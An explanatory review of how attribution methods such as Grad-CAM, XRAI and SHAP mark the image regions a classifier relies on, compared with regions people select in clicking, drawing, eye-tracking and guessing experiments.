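# Human-meaningful and model-relevant regions in explanations of image classifiers

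## Two kinds of important region and how each is found

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "lighthouse", "goldfinch" or "office". Most of today's classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and store what they learn in millions of numerical weights that nobody can read as a set of rules. Computer scientists have therefore written procedures that mark the parts of a picture on which a particular decision depended. People can also mark the parts that they think show what the picture is. The two sets of marks often differ, and psychologists and computer scientists have run many experiments to find out why.

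Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, trained ResNet-152 on photographs of 365 kinds of scene. ResNet-152 is a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters over the picture in layer after layer. It takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and outputs 365 scores, one per class. A final function, the softmax, converts these scores to percentages that add up to 100, which people usually interpret as the network's confidence in each class. The output doesn't include where in the photograph the evidence for a class was found.

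The region a network relies on matters because the network can reach a correct answer for a bad reason. In an example that Müller and colleagues repeat from earlier work, snow in the background can help a network label a dog as a husky. A network that relies on snow is likely to misclassify a husky on a beach. The same concern arises in medicine when a network reports a tumour in a brain scan and the doctor wants to know which pixels led to that result.

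A model-relevant region is a part of an image that changes a classifier's output or is enough to produce it. A human-meaningful region is a part that people select as important for the class, or from which they can recognise the class. Each definition contains two alternative tests, and a region can pass one but fail the other. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, describe a photograph of a washbasin that ResNet50 labels correctly with a confidence of 0.6. A very small set of pixels keeps the label when the rest is masked, but the confidence falls to 0.04. Another set keeps the label with a confidence of about 0.76, higher than for the whole photograph, and masking that set changes the label to "toilet seat". Both sets are model-relevant, so a map that shows only one of them is incomplete.

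### How an attribution method finds a region

An attribution method scores each part of an image by its contribution to the classifier's output. The scores form an importance map, a grid the size of the image, which software usually overlays on the image as a heat map.

The most widely used method is Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), introduced by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016). It starts from the network's last convolutional layer, which outputs a stack of feature maps. Each map is a coarse grid that records how strongly one learned filter responded at each location. They chose this layer because its filters respond to things as large as object parts and its maps still preserve location, which later layers lose.

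The procedure runs the picture through the network and takes the score $y^c$ for the class of interest $c$, before the softmax. For every cell $(i,j)$ of every feature map $A^k$ it then computes the gradient, the rate at which the score would change if the value in that cell rose a little. Averaging these gradients over all $Z$ cells of a feature map gives that map a single weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

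Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the maps up cell by cell, and sets every negative total to zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

If a network has just two feature maps, with weights 0.5 and −0.2 for "lighthouse", a cell where the maps have the values 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A cell with the values 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which is set to 0. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative totals to 0 because such cells probably belong to other classes in the picture, and without this step the explanation maps sometimes spread beyond the object.

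The finished grid is small, 14 by 14 cells in the networks they describe, so each cell stands for a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224-pixel picture. Interpolation stretches the grid to full size, which is why Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs whose edges don't follow the object's outline. The user also has to choose which class to map. Müller and colleagues always chose the true class, so if the network mistook a lighthouse for an oil rig, they still mapped what had counted towards "lighthouse".

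*XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) follows outlines much more closely. It starts with an older method, Integrated Gradients, which fades the picture in from a blank baseline and adds up each pixel's gradient along the way. Each pixel's total is multiplied by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline a black pixel scores zero, and the explanation leaves out the middle of a black beetle. XRAI avoids this by using a black and a white baseline together. Separately, it cuts the picture into overlapping patches of similar colour at six scales and widens each patch by 5 pixels to include its edge. It then builds the region greedily, at each step adding the patch whose uncovered pixels have the highest average score, until the whole picture is covered. The patches are ranked by the order in which they are added. In a photograph of two goldfinches, the top-ranked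 3 per cent of the area held one bird and the top 10 per cent held both.

SHAP takes its rule from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payoff among players who earned it jointly. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the parts of the input as the players. In a picture these can be superpixels, small patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and software can "remove" one by painting it over with an average of the pixels around it. If $F$ is the set of all superpixels and $f(S)$ the output when only the subset $S$ is visible, superpixel $i$ receives

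$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

which is its average effect over all orders in which the superpixels could appear. Suppose the output is 0.1 with nothing visible, 0.5 with only patch A, 0.3 with only patch B and 0.9 with both. A adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes after B, so it gets 0.5; B gets 0.3 by the same reckoning. The starting 0.1 plus the two shares gives back 0.9, and SHAP guarantees this adding-up for any number of parts. The price is computation. Fifty superpixels have about 10<sup>15</sup> subsets, so in practice everyone uses approximations, for instance a sample of subsets or a backward pass through the layers of the network.

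### How experimenters find the region that matters to people

The human method most similar to SHAP is a clicking task. In *Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2019) divided each of 300 photographs into 50 superpixels and showed the photographs to paid online workers with the correct label. The workers clicked the superpixels that helped them identify the object, starting with the most important, and stopped when they liked. Five workers ranked superpixels for each photograph, and a statistical model merged their rankings into one. SHAP scored the same superpixels, so the human and network rankings could be compared directly.

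Drawing gives people more freedom in choosing a region. In the experiment by Müller and colleagues, participants first named the scene and then clicked the corners of a polygon around the area they considered most relevant. Each pixel's score was the number of polygons that contained it, so with 25 participants scores could range from 0 to 25.

The experimenters also tracked the same participants' eyes. An eye tracker records fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. The experimenters assigned importance to an area around each fixation, about as wide as the area a person sees sharply. Importance peaked at the fixated spot, and the peak was higher for longer fixations. They recorded fixations once while participants categorised the scene and once after asking them to look deliberately at the relevant parts, a task they call gaze-pointing.

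None of these tasks directly measures what a person uses. People can recognise the kind of scene at a glance, before their eyes move, and their gaze then drifts to faces, bright objects and the centre of the screen. Drawing and clicking avoid that problem, but they record opinions. Someone may outline the lighthouse and leave out the coast that helped, or shade all the sand in a desert when a small patch would have been enough. An experimenter can check a region against the other half of the definition by showing it to new people, with the rest of the picture covered, and seeing whether they can name the class.

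### From a graded map to a segment

Such a test requires turning the graded map into a segment, a part of the image shown with the rest hidden. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023) ranked the pixels of each gaze, drawing, Grad-CAM and XRAI map by importance, kept the top 5 per cent and covered the rest with a black mask. In a 1024 by 1024 pixel image, 5 per cent is about 52,400 pixels, the area of a square 229 pixels wide, though a segment may consist of several separate pieces. Drawing and XRAI maps have hard-edged regions in which thousands of pixels are equally important, so the team smoothed those maps slightly before cutting out the segments.

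The figure of 5 per cent has two reasons behind it. Earlier work had found that human and network regions differ most clearly at about this size and become hard to tell apart at about 20 per cent. There was also a practical limit: in pictures of lighthouses and windmills, the gaze of all 25 people together covered only 11 per cent of the area on average and 5.3 per cent in the narrowest case, so a larger segment would have included places at which nobody had looked. Selvaraju and colleagues had cut their maps differently, keeping everything above 15 per cent of the highest value. Under that rule the area varies from picture to picture, and a method could win a recognition test just by showing more. A fixed area removes the advantage, at the cost of treating a map with one sharp peak and a map with none as equally definite. (Some methods go on to cluster the segments of many pictures into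 "concepts", such as wheels or fur.)

### Faithfulness and interpretability

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the classifier used. Interpretability is how well people can make sense of the explanation. Experimenters measure it by people's ratings or by their performance, such as how quickly and correctly they name the class. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language-processing systems, defines a related term, plausibility, as how convincing an explanation is to people. According to the paper, an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful may be the worst case.

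Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, produced that case on purpose. They took a standard network design, VGG16, and fixed at zero the weights that carry information from the bottom of the picture to the later layers, so the lowest 54 of 224 rows, 24 per cent of the area, could not affect any score. After training on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, the network's top five predictions still included the right class 87 per cent of the time. They then made 200 test pictures with one animal in the upper part and another of the same kind in this bottom strip. Grad-CAM marked the lower animal too, and the strip held about 22 per cent of the heat map's strength, measured by its norm. A viewer would find the map sensible because it highlights an animal of the right species.

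The error comes from the weight $\alpha_k^c$. Each feature map gets one weight for its whole surface, so activity in the strip counts as much as activity above it, even though the later layers discard activity in the strip. HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each cell by its own gradient, highlighted nothing in the strip, but it also left 61 per cent of the picture blank, far more than the strip covers. Ordinary networks don't block off part of the image in this way, so the 22 per cent figure shows that the error can happen but is weak evidence of how large it usually is.

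Kelly and Chockler give an example of the opposite case. A ResNet50 correctly labels their photograph of a ladybird, and their search finds a minimal set of pixels that keeps the label when a mask covers all the others. This set is certain to be sufficient for this network under this mask, because the search tested it on the network. However, Kelly and Chockler do not claim that people can interpret such sets, which are often very small. The sets are also fragile. Adding at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph changes the label to "eft", a young newt. Sufficient input subsets, which are minimal sets of pixels that keep the network's confidence above a threshold, are closely related.

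Faithfulness is usually harder to check than this, because most maps have a vaguer meaning than "these pixels suffice". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results. A good score on these tests is also weak evidence that a map will help users. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies, found that automated quality scores typically differ from the results when people use the maps.

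### Measuring how far two regions agree

Suppose a person and an attribution method each pick the five most important cells in a picture divided into a 10-by-10 grid, and three cells are on both lists. Together the lists cover 5 + 5 − 3 = 7 cells, so the intersection over union, also known as the Jaccard similarity, is 3/7, or about 0.43. Precision at 5 is the share of the method's top five that the person also picked, here 3/5 = 0.6. The Dice score is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, here 6/10 = 0.6. It always equals the precision when the two regions are the same size.

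How high a score of 0.6 is depends on how much overlap chance alone would produce. If the method had picked its cells at random, each would have had a 5 in 100 chance of matching one of the person's, so the expected overlap would be 0.25 cells. Three shared cells are twelve times that, and three or more would occur by chance about 6 times in 10,000. With 50 superpixels instead of 100 cells, the expected overlap doubles to 0.5, so scores from different studies can't be compared without knowing the number of units. Real regions are also far from random, because photographers put their subject in the middle and people tend to look at the centre anyway. The expected overlap is therefore above 0.25 cells even for two maps that have nothing else in common.

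These measures give a score of zero whenever two regions don't overlap, whether they are side by side or in opposite corners. Zhang and colleagues therefore add two measures. The earth mover's distance is the least work needed to move one distribution of importance, as if it were soil, to match the other. Kendall's tau compares the superpixels' order of importance and ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Another option is to correlate the two graded maps pixel by pixel, without cutting them into regions first.

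### Five readings of a mismatch

A low score on any of these measures does not identify its cause. Müller and colleagues, in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, suggest that the cause may lie in the network, the attribution method or the people. Other work adds the display and the picture itself. Several of these causes can apply at once.

The network may use unsuitable regions. Some networks trained to recognise skin diseases responded more to the presence of lips, hair or fingernails than to the state of the skin. If photographs of one disease mostly show mouths, lips help to identify that disease within the collection but are a poor cue in a clinic. Hiding the lips and measuring the change in the network's score for the disease directly tests whether the network relies on them.

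Alternatively, the attribution method may misrepresent the network, as Grad-CAM did with the dead strip. In ordinary networks, the warning sign is that two methods disagree about the same decision. When applied to the same ResNet's "dining room" classifications, Grad-CAM tended to highlight the dishes on the table, while XRAI tended to highlight plain areas with clear edges, such as a chair seat or a window. Such a disagreement does not show which method is wrong, and the two may be measuring different things.

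People may misjudge which parts of an image they use. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people rely on more context than their clicks show. If so, the human map is a poor standard for judging a network. To find out, researchers would need to test whether other people can recognise the picture from that map.

The display can also mislead people or the model. XRAI often selected computer monitors in offices, but people struggled to identify them when they were cut out and shown as dark squares surrounded by black. People can also misread heat maps. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022) applied XRAI to a model that predicts whether people will think an element on a phone screen is tappable. A hot area on the map influenced the prediction for a particular button but need not be tappable itself, and users needed some practice to understand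 this distinction. Masks can mislead networks too, because a network can mistake a sharp corner in the mask for a feature of the object.

Because of that last problem, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) used masks with softened edges in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, which investigates the remaining possibility, that an image contains several regions that each suffice. They divided ImageNet pictures into 7 by 7 patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90 per cent of the network's original confidence. For 80 per cent of the pictures, ten patches or fewer, about a fifth of the area, were enough. It is less clear how often a picture has a second such set. They report an average of nearly two sets with no patch in common, but their breakdown by picture gives 79 per cent of pictures only one, which is hard to reconcile with that average. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening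 (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, used a different search and also found more than one explanation for many images. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) extends the patch search to superpixels.

When a picture has several regions that are each enough for the network to classify the object, hiding one of them and keeping only that one lead to opposite conclusions about its importance. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes pictures in which a small patch is enough for classification, but removing it does not lower the network's confidence because the network can use other cues. In such a picture, a person might mark a bird's head and an explanation method its wing. The two regions do not overlap, but either could be enough for the network to classify the bird.

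## People and three networks rank the same segments

If people, like networks, can recognise an object from any of several regions, then overlap between the regions chosen by a person and by an attribution method is a poor guide to which region helps people recognise it. Zhang and colleagues measured both overlap and helpfulness on the same 300 photographs. They took the superpixel rankings from their clicking task and from SHAP, then uncovered the superpixels in each order for new workers, who had to guess the object.

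### The ranking task

The study used 300 ImageNet photographs, six from each of 50 classes. Three researchers chose classes that most people know and whose names have only one meaning, which ruled out "crane". All three networks classified every photograph correctly, so the results don't cover images that a network misclassifies.

VGG19, from 2014, is a plain stack of 19 layers with 144 million weights. Inception-V3 replaces large filters with several small ones and has only 24 million weights. Inception-ResNet-V2 has 56 million weights in 572 layers, with shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the next few layers. Zhang and colleagues call it "ResNet", but it is a different network from ResNet-50 and ResNet-152. All three were trained on the same 1.2 million photographs.

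Sixty-eight workers from 17 countries produced the human rankings. The instructions explicitly encouraged them to include superpixels that showed helpful context as well as the object. To see whether workers agreed, Zhang and colleagues used rank-biased overlap, which suits lists of different lengths and gives most weight to the top:

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

Here $A_d$ is the share of the first $d$ items that two lists have in common, and $p$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight falls down the list. If one worker clicks sleeve, sash, hem and another clicks sleeve, collar, sash, then $A_1$ is 1, $A_2$ is 1/2 and $A_3$ is 2/3. Identical lists score 1. The average over pairs of workers was 0.7, which Zhang and colleagues consider high. They don't give the value of $p$ they used, and with a small $p$ the score depends mostly on the first click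 or two.

The researchers merged each photograph's five rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, which gives every superpixel a strength and treats a ranking as a series of draws. In each draw, a remaining superpixel's chance of being picked is proportional to its strength. If three superpixels have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, the probability of drawing them in that order is 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3. The fitted strengths make the workers' rankings as probable as possible. The researchers put superpixels that nobody had clicked at the end of the list in random order.

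SHAP's top five superpixels for Inception-V3 matched the human selection with a precision of 0.89 on easy photographs and 0.83 on difficult ones. For Inception-ResNet-V2 the figures were 0.87 and 0.81, and for VGG19 only 0.43 and 0.44.

The paper leaves unclear what counted as a match, which affects how bad VGG19's score is. If only the workers' own top five superpixels counted, random picks would score 0.1. If all of the superpixels they clicked counted, about 18 per photograph, random picks would score 18/50, or 0.36, and VGG19 would be barely above chance. Other results favour the second reading. Kendall's tau between the human and VGG19 orders was 0.01 on easy photographs and 0.00 on difficult ones, as expected for unrelated lists. For Inception-V3 on easy photographs, precision fell from 0.89 at five superpixels to 0.77 at ten, whereas the overlap between two growing lists would normally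 rise. If the second reading is right, people had clicked most of the superpixels that SHAP ranked highest for the two Inception networks, but often not early, as tau was only about 0.3 for these networks even on easy photographs.

### Guessing from the uncovered parts

In the second task, 309 new workers from 41 countries played 6,000 rounds, five for each photograph in each of the four orders. Each worker saw only one kind of order and was not told whether it came from people or a network. A round began with one visible superpixel. The worker could type up to three guesses or ask for another superpixel, and the whole photograph appeared after 25 superpixels. The worker who needed the fewest superpixels in a group of five earned a bonus of 3 US cents. Zhang and colleagues accepted synonyms and one-letter misspellings.

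The result for each photograph was the median number of superpixels its five workers needed, so if they needed 4, 5, 6, 10 and 11, the result was 6. The workers' own ratings after guessing determined whether a photograph counted as easy or difficult.

| Order of uncovering | Precision at 5 (easy / difficult) | Recognised within 5 superpixels | Recognised in total | Mean superpixels needed (easy / difficult) |
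|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 33 | 217 | 9.6 / 14.6 |
| Inception-V3 | 0.89 / 0.83 | 21 | 236 | 10.7 / 15.5 |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 0.87 / 0.81 | 62 | 222 | 8.7 / 14.3 |
| VGG19 | 0.43 / 0.44 | 16 | 244 | 13.1 / 15.8 |

With five superpixels visible, a tenth of the total, people recognised nearly twice as many photographs with the Inception-ResNet-V2 order as with the human order. Inception-V3 had matched people's choices slightly better than Inception-ResNet-V2, but its order led to only a third as many early recognitions. The VGG19 order, which had almost nothing in common with the human one, was the slowest but led to the most recognitions in the end. Overlap with people's choices therefore did not predict how well an order helped people recognise photographs, either early or overall.

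The networks' orders do less well when compared with the human order photograph by photograph. Guessers needed fewer superpixels with the Inception-ResNet-V2 order on 130 photographs and with the human order on 98. But the human order did slightly better than the other two networks' orders, beating Inception-V3's by 126 photographs to 112 and VGG19's by 127 to 114. On difficult photographs alone, VGG19's order beat the human one by 42 to 18.

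Zhang and colleagues also calculated how differently two orders $j$ and $k$ performed over $N$ photographs:

$$D(j,k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{|m_{i,j}-m_{i,k}|}{Z}$$

where $m_{i,j}$ is the median number of superpixels needed for photograph $i$ and $Z$ is the maximum number. Compared with the human order, Inception-ResNet-V2 scored 0.221, Inception-V3 0.209 and VGG19 0.207. The network with the least overlap was thus the most similar to people in how its order performed, though by a very small margin. The measure ignores direction, so an order that is much better than the human one counts as just as dissonant as one that is much worse.

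### Kimonos, boathouses and context

In the photographs on which Inception-ResNet-V2 did much better, Zhang and colleagues found that workers had concentrated on the object, while the network's ranking also included its surroundings. In a photograph of women wearing kimonos, the workers ranked parts of the garment highest, but the networks' top superpixels also included faces and hands. Including these probably helps a guesser, because patterned silk could belong to a cushion or a curtain, and a face next to it suggests clothing.

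In a photograph of a boathouse, the workers' first five superpixels again covered mostly the object, while SHAP ranked sky, river and grass highly for the networks. This time Zhang and colleagues judged the human choice better. Sky, water and grass could equally well surround a bridge or a canoe, but a piece of the building narrows the possibilities much more.

Photographs like the kimono led Zhang and colleagues to think that people select too little context. Workers left context out even though the researchers had encouraged them to include it, which makes this more convincing. The guessing times also fit. On easy photographs, guessers took 120 seconds on average with the human order and 82 to 91 seconds with the networks' orders, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to recognize without its surroundings.

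However, context can't be the whole explanation, because the rankings for Inception-V3 and VGG19 also included it and both led to fewer early recognitions than the human order. VGG19's ranking tended to put context before the key parts of the object, which would explain why guessers were slow but eventually successful with its order. Early recognition seems to require a telling piece of the object together with something that shows what kind of thing it is. Sometimes a single superpixel is enough. For one photograph of a coil, guessers needed a median of two superpixels in the Inception-ResNet-V2 order and more than 20 in every other order. Zhang and colleagues did not count how many of each order's early superpixels lay on the object, so the evidence about context consists mainly of examples.

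### Weak points in the comparison

The mean numbers of superpixels cover only the photographs that guessers recognised, so an order that fails on the hardest photographs gets a misleadingly low mean. A rough correction is to count every unrecognised photograph as 25 superpixels, the point at which the whole picture appeared. The means over all 300 photographs are then about 13.7 for Inception-ResNet-V2, 14.6 for both the human order and Inception-V3, and 15.8 for VGG19. Inception-ResNet-V2 still has the lowest mean, but the human order no longer has an advantage over Inception-V3.

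The significance tests are inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues report that Inception-ResNet-V2's ranking differed significantly from those of people and the two other networks on easy photographs, but only from those of the two networks on difficult ones. Their test statistics are also written as if there were three groups, although there were four.

Each list ends with superpixels in random order, which affects the total number of recognitions. Workers had ranked about 18 superpixels, so guessers in the human condition saw random pieces after that. SHAP also left many superpixels unranked for the two smaller networks, but it scored nearly all of them for VGG19. VGG19 may therefore lead in total recognitions because its ranked list is longer, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. This does not affect the result for the first five superpixels.

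Zhang and colleagues did not test how well people guess when the whole order is random. *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods* (Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2021) included this baseline, but no order set by people. About 3,200 workers picked the right label from a short list as more and more pixels appeared, starting with 5 per cent. Averaged over all levels of exposure, accuracy was 0.64 with Grad-CAM's order and 0.33 with a random order for food photographs, and 0.75 and 0.35 for animals. The order clearly matters, and Lu and colleagues think Grad-CAM did best of the four methods they compared because it uncovers connected areas rather than scattered dots.

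The same experiment shows why success at guessing does not test faithfulness. A guessing task measures only how much the uncovered region helps a person. When Lu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels and gave the rest to the network, Grad-CAM came last on food, and removing its top pixels harmed the network slightly less than removing random ones. But when they kept only the top pixels, Grad-CAM came first. The removal test may favour methods that mark scattered pixels because scattered holes can act like noise that confuses a network.

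### Choosing for oneself or for somebody else

Perhaps the most important limitation is in the instructions for the ranking task. Zhang and colleagues didn't ask the workers, who knew the label, to choose parts that would help a stranger guess the object. They avoided that goal on purpose, because a network doesn't classify pictures to help anyone. But they judged the human ranking by how well it helped strangers. Someone who already knows that the picture shows a kimono has little reason to click a face.

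*What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2017) describes an older game, Clicktionary, that gave people the missing task. One player saw the picture and uncovered small squares of it with the mouse for a partner, who started with a blank screen and typed guesses. Pairs scored better when they needed fewer squares. Players agreed strongly on what to show. The researchers split them into two random groups, and the groups' maps had a rank correlation of 0.88 in one experiment and 0.79 in another. The players' maps had a correlation of only 0.33 with maps of the network VGG16, even for the most similar of three attribution methods. So people who choose for a partner still differ from a network. But the partners never saw regions in a network's order, so the game can't show whether people's choices or a network's help a partner more.

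Morrison, Jain and colleagues (2023) came close to testing this directly in *Eye into AI*. They showed 50 players ten pieces of a picture, the five that an attribution method ranked highest for the network GoogLeNet and the five it ranked lowest. The players chose the four they thought would be the best hints for other players. With Grad-CAM, 86 per cent of the chosen pieces were from the top five, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. With LIME, which scores superpixels by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs, the figure was 68.5 per cent. The guessers saw pieces only in the methods' own orders or in random orders, never the hints that players had picked. It is still unknown whether people trying to help would beat Inception-ResNet-V2's 62 early recognitions.

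### A timed version with human maps

Dawoud, Samek and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods*, used human maps from ClickMe, a game in which players help a network recognise an object. Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Learning what and where to attend* as a one-player successor to Clicktionary. Its 1,235 players painted over the parts of a photograph that were most informative for recognising the object, and the network had seven seconds to name it from those parts. Although players were helping a machine rather than another person, their maps correlated strongly with those from Clicktionary. People could also recognise objects from the marked parts. In a test with flashed pictures, participants' accuracy at telling animals from other things reached its maximum when they saw 40 per cent of the marked area, about 6 per cent of the picture.

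Dawoud and colleagues took 102 photographs from 17 classes and compared the ClickMe maps with three ways of explaining ResNet-50 or a network built on it:

- Occlusion slides a black patch, here 32 pixels wide, across the picture and records how far the network's confidence falls at each position.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it back through the network. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. If two units contributed 2 and 1 to a unit with relevance 6, they receive 4 and 2.
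- ProtoPNet is a network that compares parts of a picture with typical parts it has learned. Dawoud and colleagues used only its map of where the best-matching part appeared, a grid of 7 by 7 cells.

Each round began with a nearly black screen, and more of the photograph appeared every four seconds, in 15 steps. Participants had a minute to enter the class with the help of a list. Seventy-six people registered, and they completed 3,836 rounds. Many of those who gave details about themselves had a background in computer science.

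| Source of the order | Rounds with the right answer | Mean pixels uncovered | Photographs on which it needed the fewest pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClickMe (human) | 81% | 3,007 | 43 |
| LRP | 84% | 3,332 | 16 |
| Occlusion | 75% | 3,146 | 29 |
| ProtoPNet | 88% | 4,662 | 14 |

Dawoud and colleagues conclude that the attribution methods can match human explanations. That seems fair for LRP. If the rounds were divided evenly, each source had about 960, so a gap of three percentage points could be due to chance. Occlusion's lower rate is harder to explain by chance.

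ProtoPNet's first place is less meaningful than it seems, because the sources could uncover different amounts of the picture. A ClickMe order ended once everything that players had painted was uncovered. LRP and occlusion could continue to at least 10 per cent of the picture, and ProtoPNet to a sixth. Limiting every source to the same area would have removed ProtoPNet's advantage.

The human maps were also at a disadvantage because ClickMe stored how often players painted each pixel but not when. Dawoud and colleagues therefore had to uncover the most-painted pixels first, an order that nobody chose. This could break a single stroke across an object into scattered specks, though they point out that it may also have helped by showing clues from several places at once.

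Despite these differences, in both studies people could recognise objects about as well from regions that an attribution method ranked highly as from regions that other people selected. Overlap between the two kinds of region was a poor predictor of recognition. Zhang and colleagues found similar overlap for two networks whose orders gave very different early results. Dawoud and colleagues found broadly similar recognition even though LRP maps correlated only weakly with the human maps, and the other two methods' maps often correlated not at all or slightly negatively. In both studies, the best source of regions varied from picture to picture.

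The studies differ on whether people choose worse than the best method. In the timed study, the human order uncovered the fewest pixels on average. It also uncovered the fewest for 43 of the 102 photographs, more than any single method did. This may be because ClickMe asked people to choose regions that would help, but participants also had only 17 possible answers. With so few options, a beak or a wheel may be enough, and context matters less than when a guesser must come up with "kimono" unaided. The claim that people select too little context is therefore best supported for open guessing with regions that people chose for themselves.

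### Older and newer networks

These networks are all about ten years old. VGG19 dates from 2014, ResNet-50 from 2015, and the papers on the two Inception networks from 2016 and 2017. Zhang and colleagues thought that networks closer to people also generalise better, because VGG19 had both the lowest overlap and the lowest accuracy. The trend covers only three networks, and whether it holds for all three depends on which of the paper's accuracy figures one uses. The results table gives Inception-V3 80 per cent and Inception-ResNet-V2 79 per cent, the same order as their overlap. Elsewhere the paper gives 78.8 and 82.2 per cent, which would make the network with less overlap the more accurate of the two.

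Larger comparisons contradict the trend for more accurate networks. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared 84 networks with the ClickMe maps and expressed each correlation as a share of the agreement between people. The best match, DenseNet121, reached 38 per cent. As accuracy rose above DenseNet121's, the match got worse. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network, classified 85.8 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly but reached only 22 per cent of the agreement between people. People again selected less context than the networks used, and concentrated on parts such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) found the same decline among hundreds of networks, including newer designs, some of which relied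 on backgrounds or watermarks.

Both comparisons used gradient-based maps of how strongly each pixel affects the output, so part of the gap may come from the attribution method. The average of all human maps, which is mostly a blob in the middle, matched individual human maps better than about half of the 84 networks did, so the correlations are also low by this simple standard. Still, the precision of 0.89 that Zhang and colleagues found for Inception-V3 is probably a poor estimate for a recent network. Overlap did not predict how well the three old networks' rankings helped people guess, so it may not predict this for a recent network either.

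## How the task changes which regions people choose

The human maps in these comparisons came from different tasks. Zhang and colleagues' workers ranked pieces of an object whose name they knew, while ClickMe players painted parts of an image for a network that had to identify the object. If people choose different regions for different tasks, there may be no single human-meaningful region to compare a network with, and some of the mismatch between people and networks may come from the experimenter's choice of task.

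In their work on scene photographs, Müller and colleagues describe two pilot studies that suggest the task affects which regions people choose. Yang and colleagues (2022) found that people who looked freely at a picture often looked at irrelevant objects, while people who had to explain why the picture matched its label looked mainly at key features. Das and colleagues (2017) had people use the mouse to sharpen parts of a blurred picture so they could answer a question about it. The maps of sharpened regions that best helped new people answer came from participants who knew the answer but had seen only the blurred picture. Neither team tested whether changing the task brought people's regions closer to a network's.

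### Three tasks on the same photographs

Müller and colleagues tested this with 25 participants, who went through the same 60 photographs three times, pressing one of six keys each time to name the class. Lighthouses and windmills can be recognised from a single object. Offices and dining rooms depend on several objects and their arrangement, and deserts and wheat fields depend on the overall look of the scene.

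In the first round, the eye tracker recorded participants' spontaneous gaze. In the second they did the gaze-pointing task, and in the third they drew polygons.

The team merged all participants' data into one map per picture and task, and compared each map with the Grad-CAM map of their ResNet-152. The first number in each cell below is the Dice score for the most important 5 per cent of the picture. Two random regions of that size would score about 0.05 on average. The second number is the correlation between the complete maps.

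| Maps compared | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous gaze and Grad-CAM | 0.40 / 0.31 | 0.20 / 0.24 | 0.13 / 0.30 |
| Gaze-pointing and Grad-CAM | 0.37 / 0.33 | 0.28 / 0.26 | 0.13 / 0.28 |
| Drawing and Grad-CAM | 0.53 / 0.55 | 0.31 / 0.52 | 0.06 / 0.55 |
| Spontaneous gaze and gaze-pointing | 0.66 / 0.64 | 0.54 / 0.80 | 0.44 / 0.74 |
| Spontaneous gaze and drawing | 0.57 / 0.28 | 0.36 / 0.50 | 0.17 / 0.40 |
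| Gaze-pointing and drawing | 0.60 / 0.38 | 0.42 / 0.53 | 0.30 / 0.46 |

For objects, the regions people drew were clearly the closest to the network's, as measured by the Dice score. For indoor scenes, the regions from spontaneous gaze were the furthest from the network's, and the two deliberate tasks scored about equally well. For landscapes, the three tasks did not differ reliably, and drawing scored at about chance level.

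### Why drawing came closer for objects

People looking at a lighthouse also looked at boats and other eye-catching things nearby. When they drew, nearly everyone outlined just the building, and they differed mainly in how carefully they traced it. Grad-CAM also did not highlight the boats when a lighthouse stood by the sea, so glances at other objects caused much of the mismatch between gaze and Grad-CAM.

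Even so, the regions people drew and the regions Grad-CAM marked shared only about half their area. Grad-CAM tended to mark the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill, while people preferred the upper part, which is more distinctive. It did worse in unusual settings, marking a car next to a lighthouse in a town and missing a lighthouse in the snow altogether.

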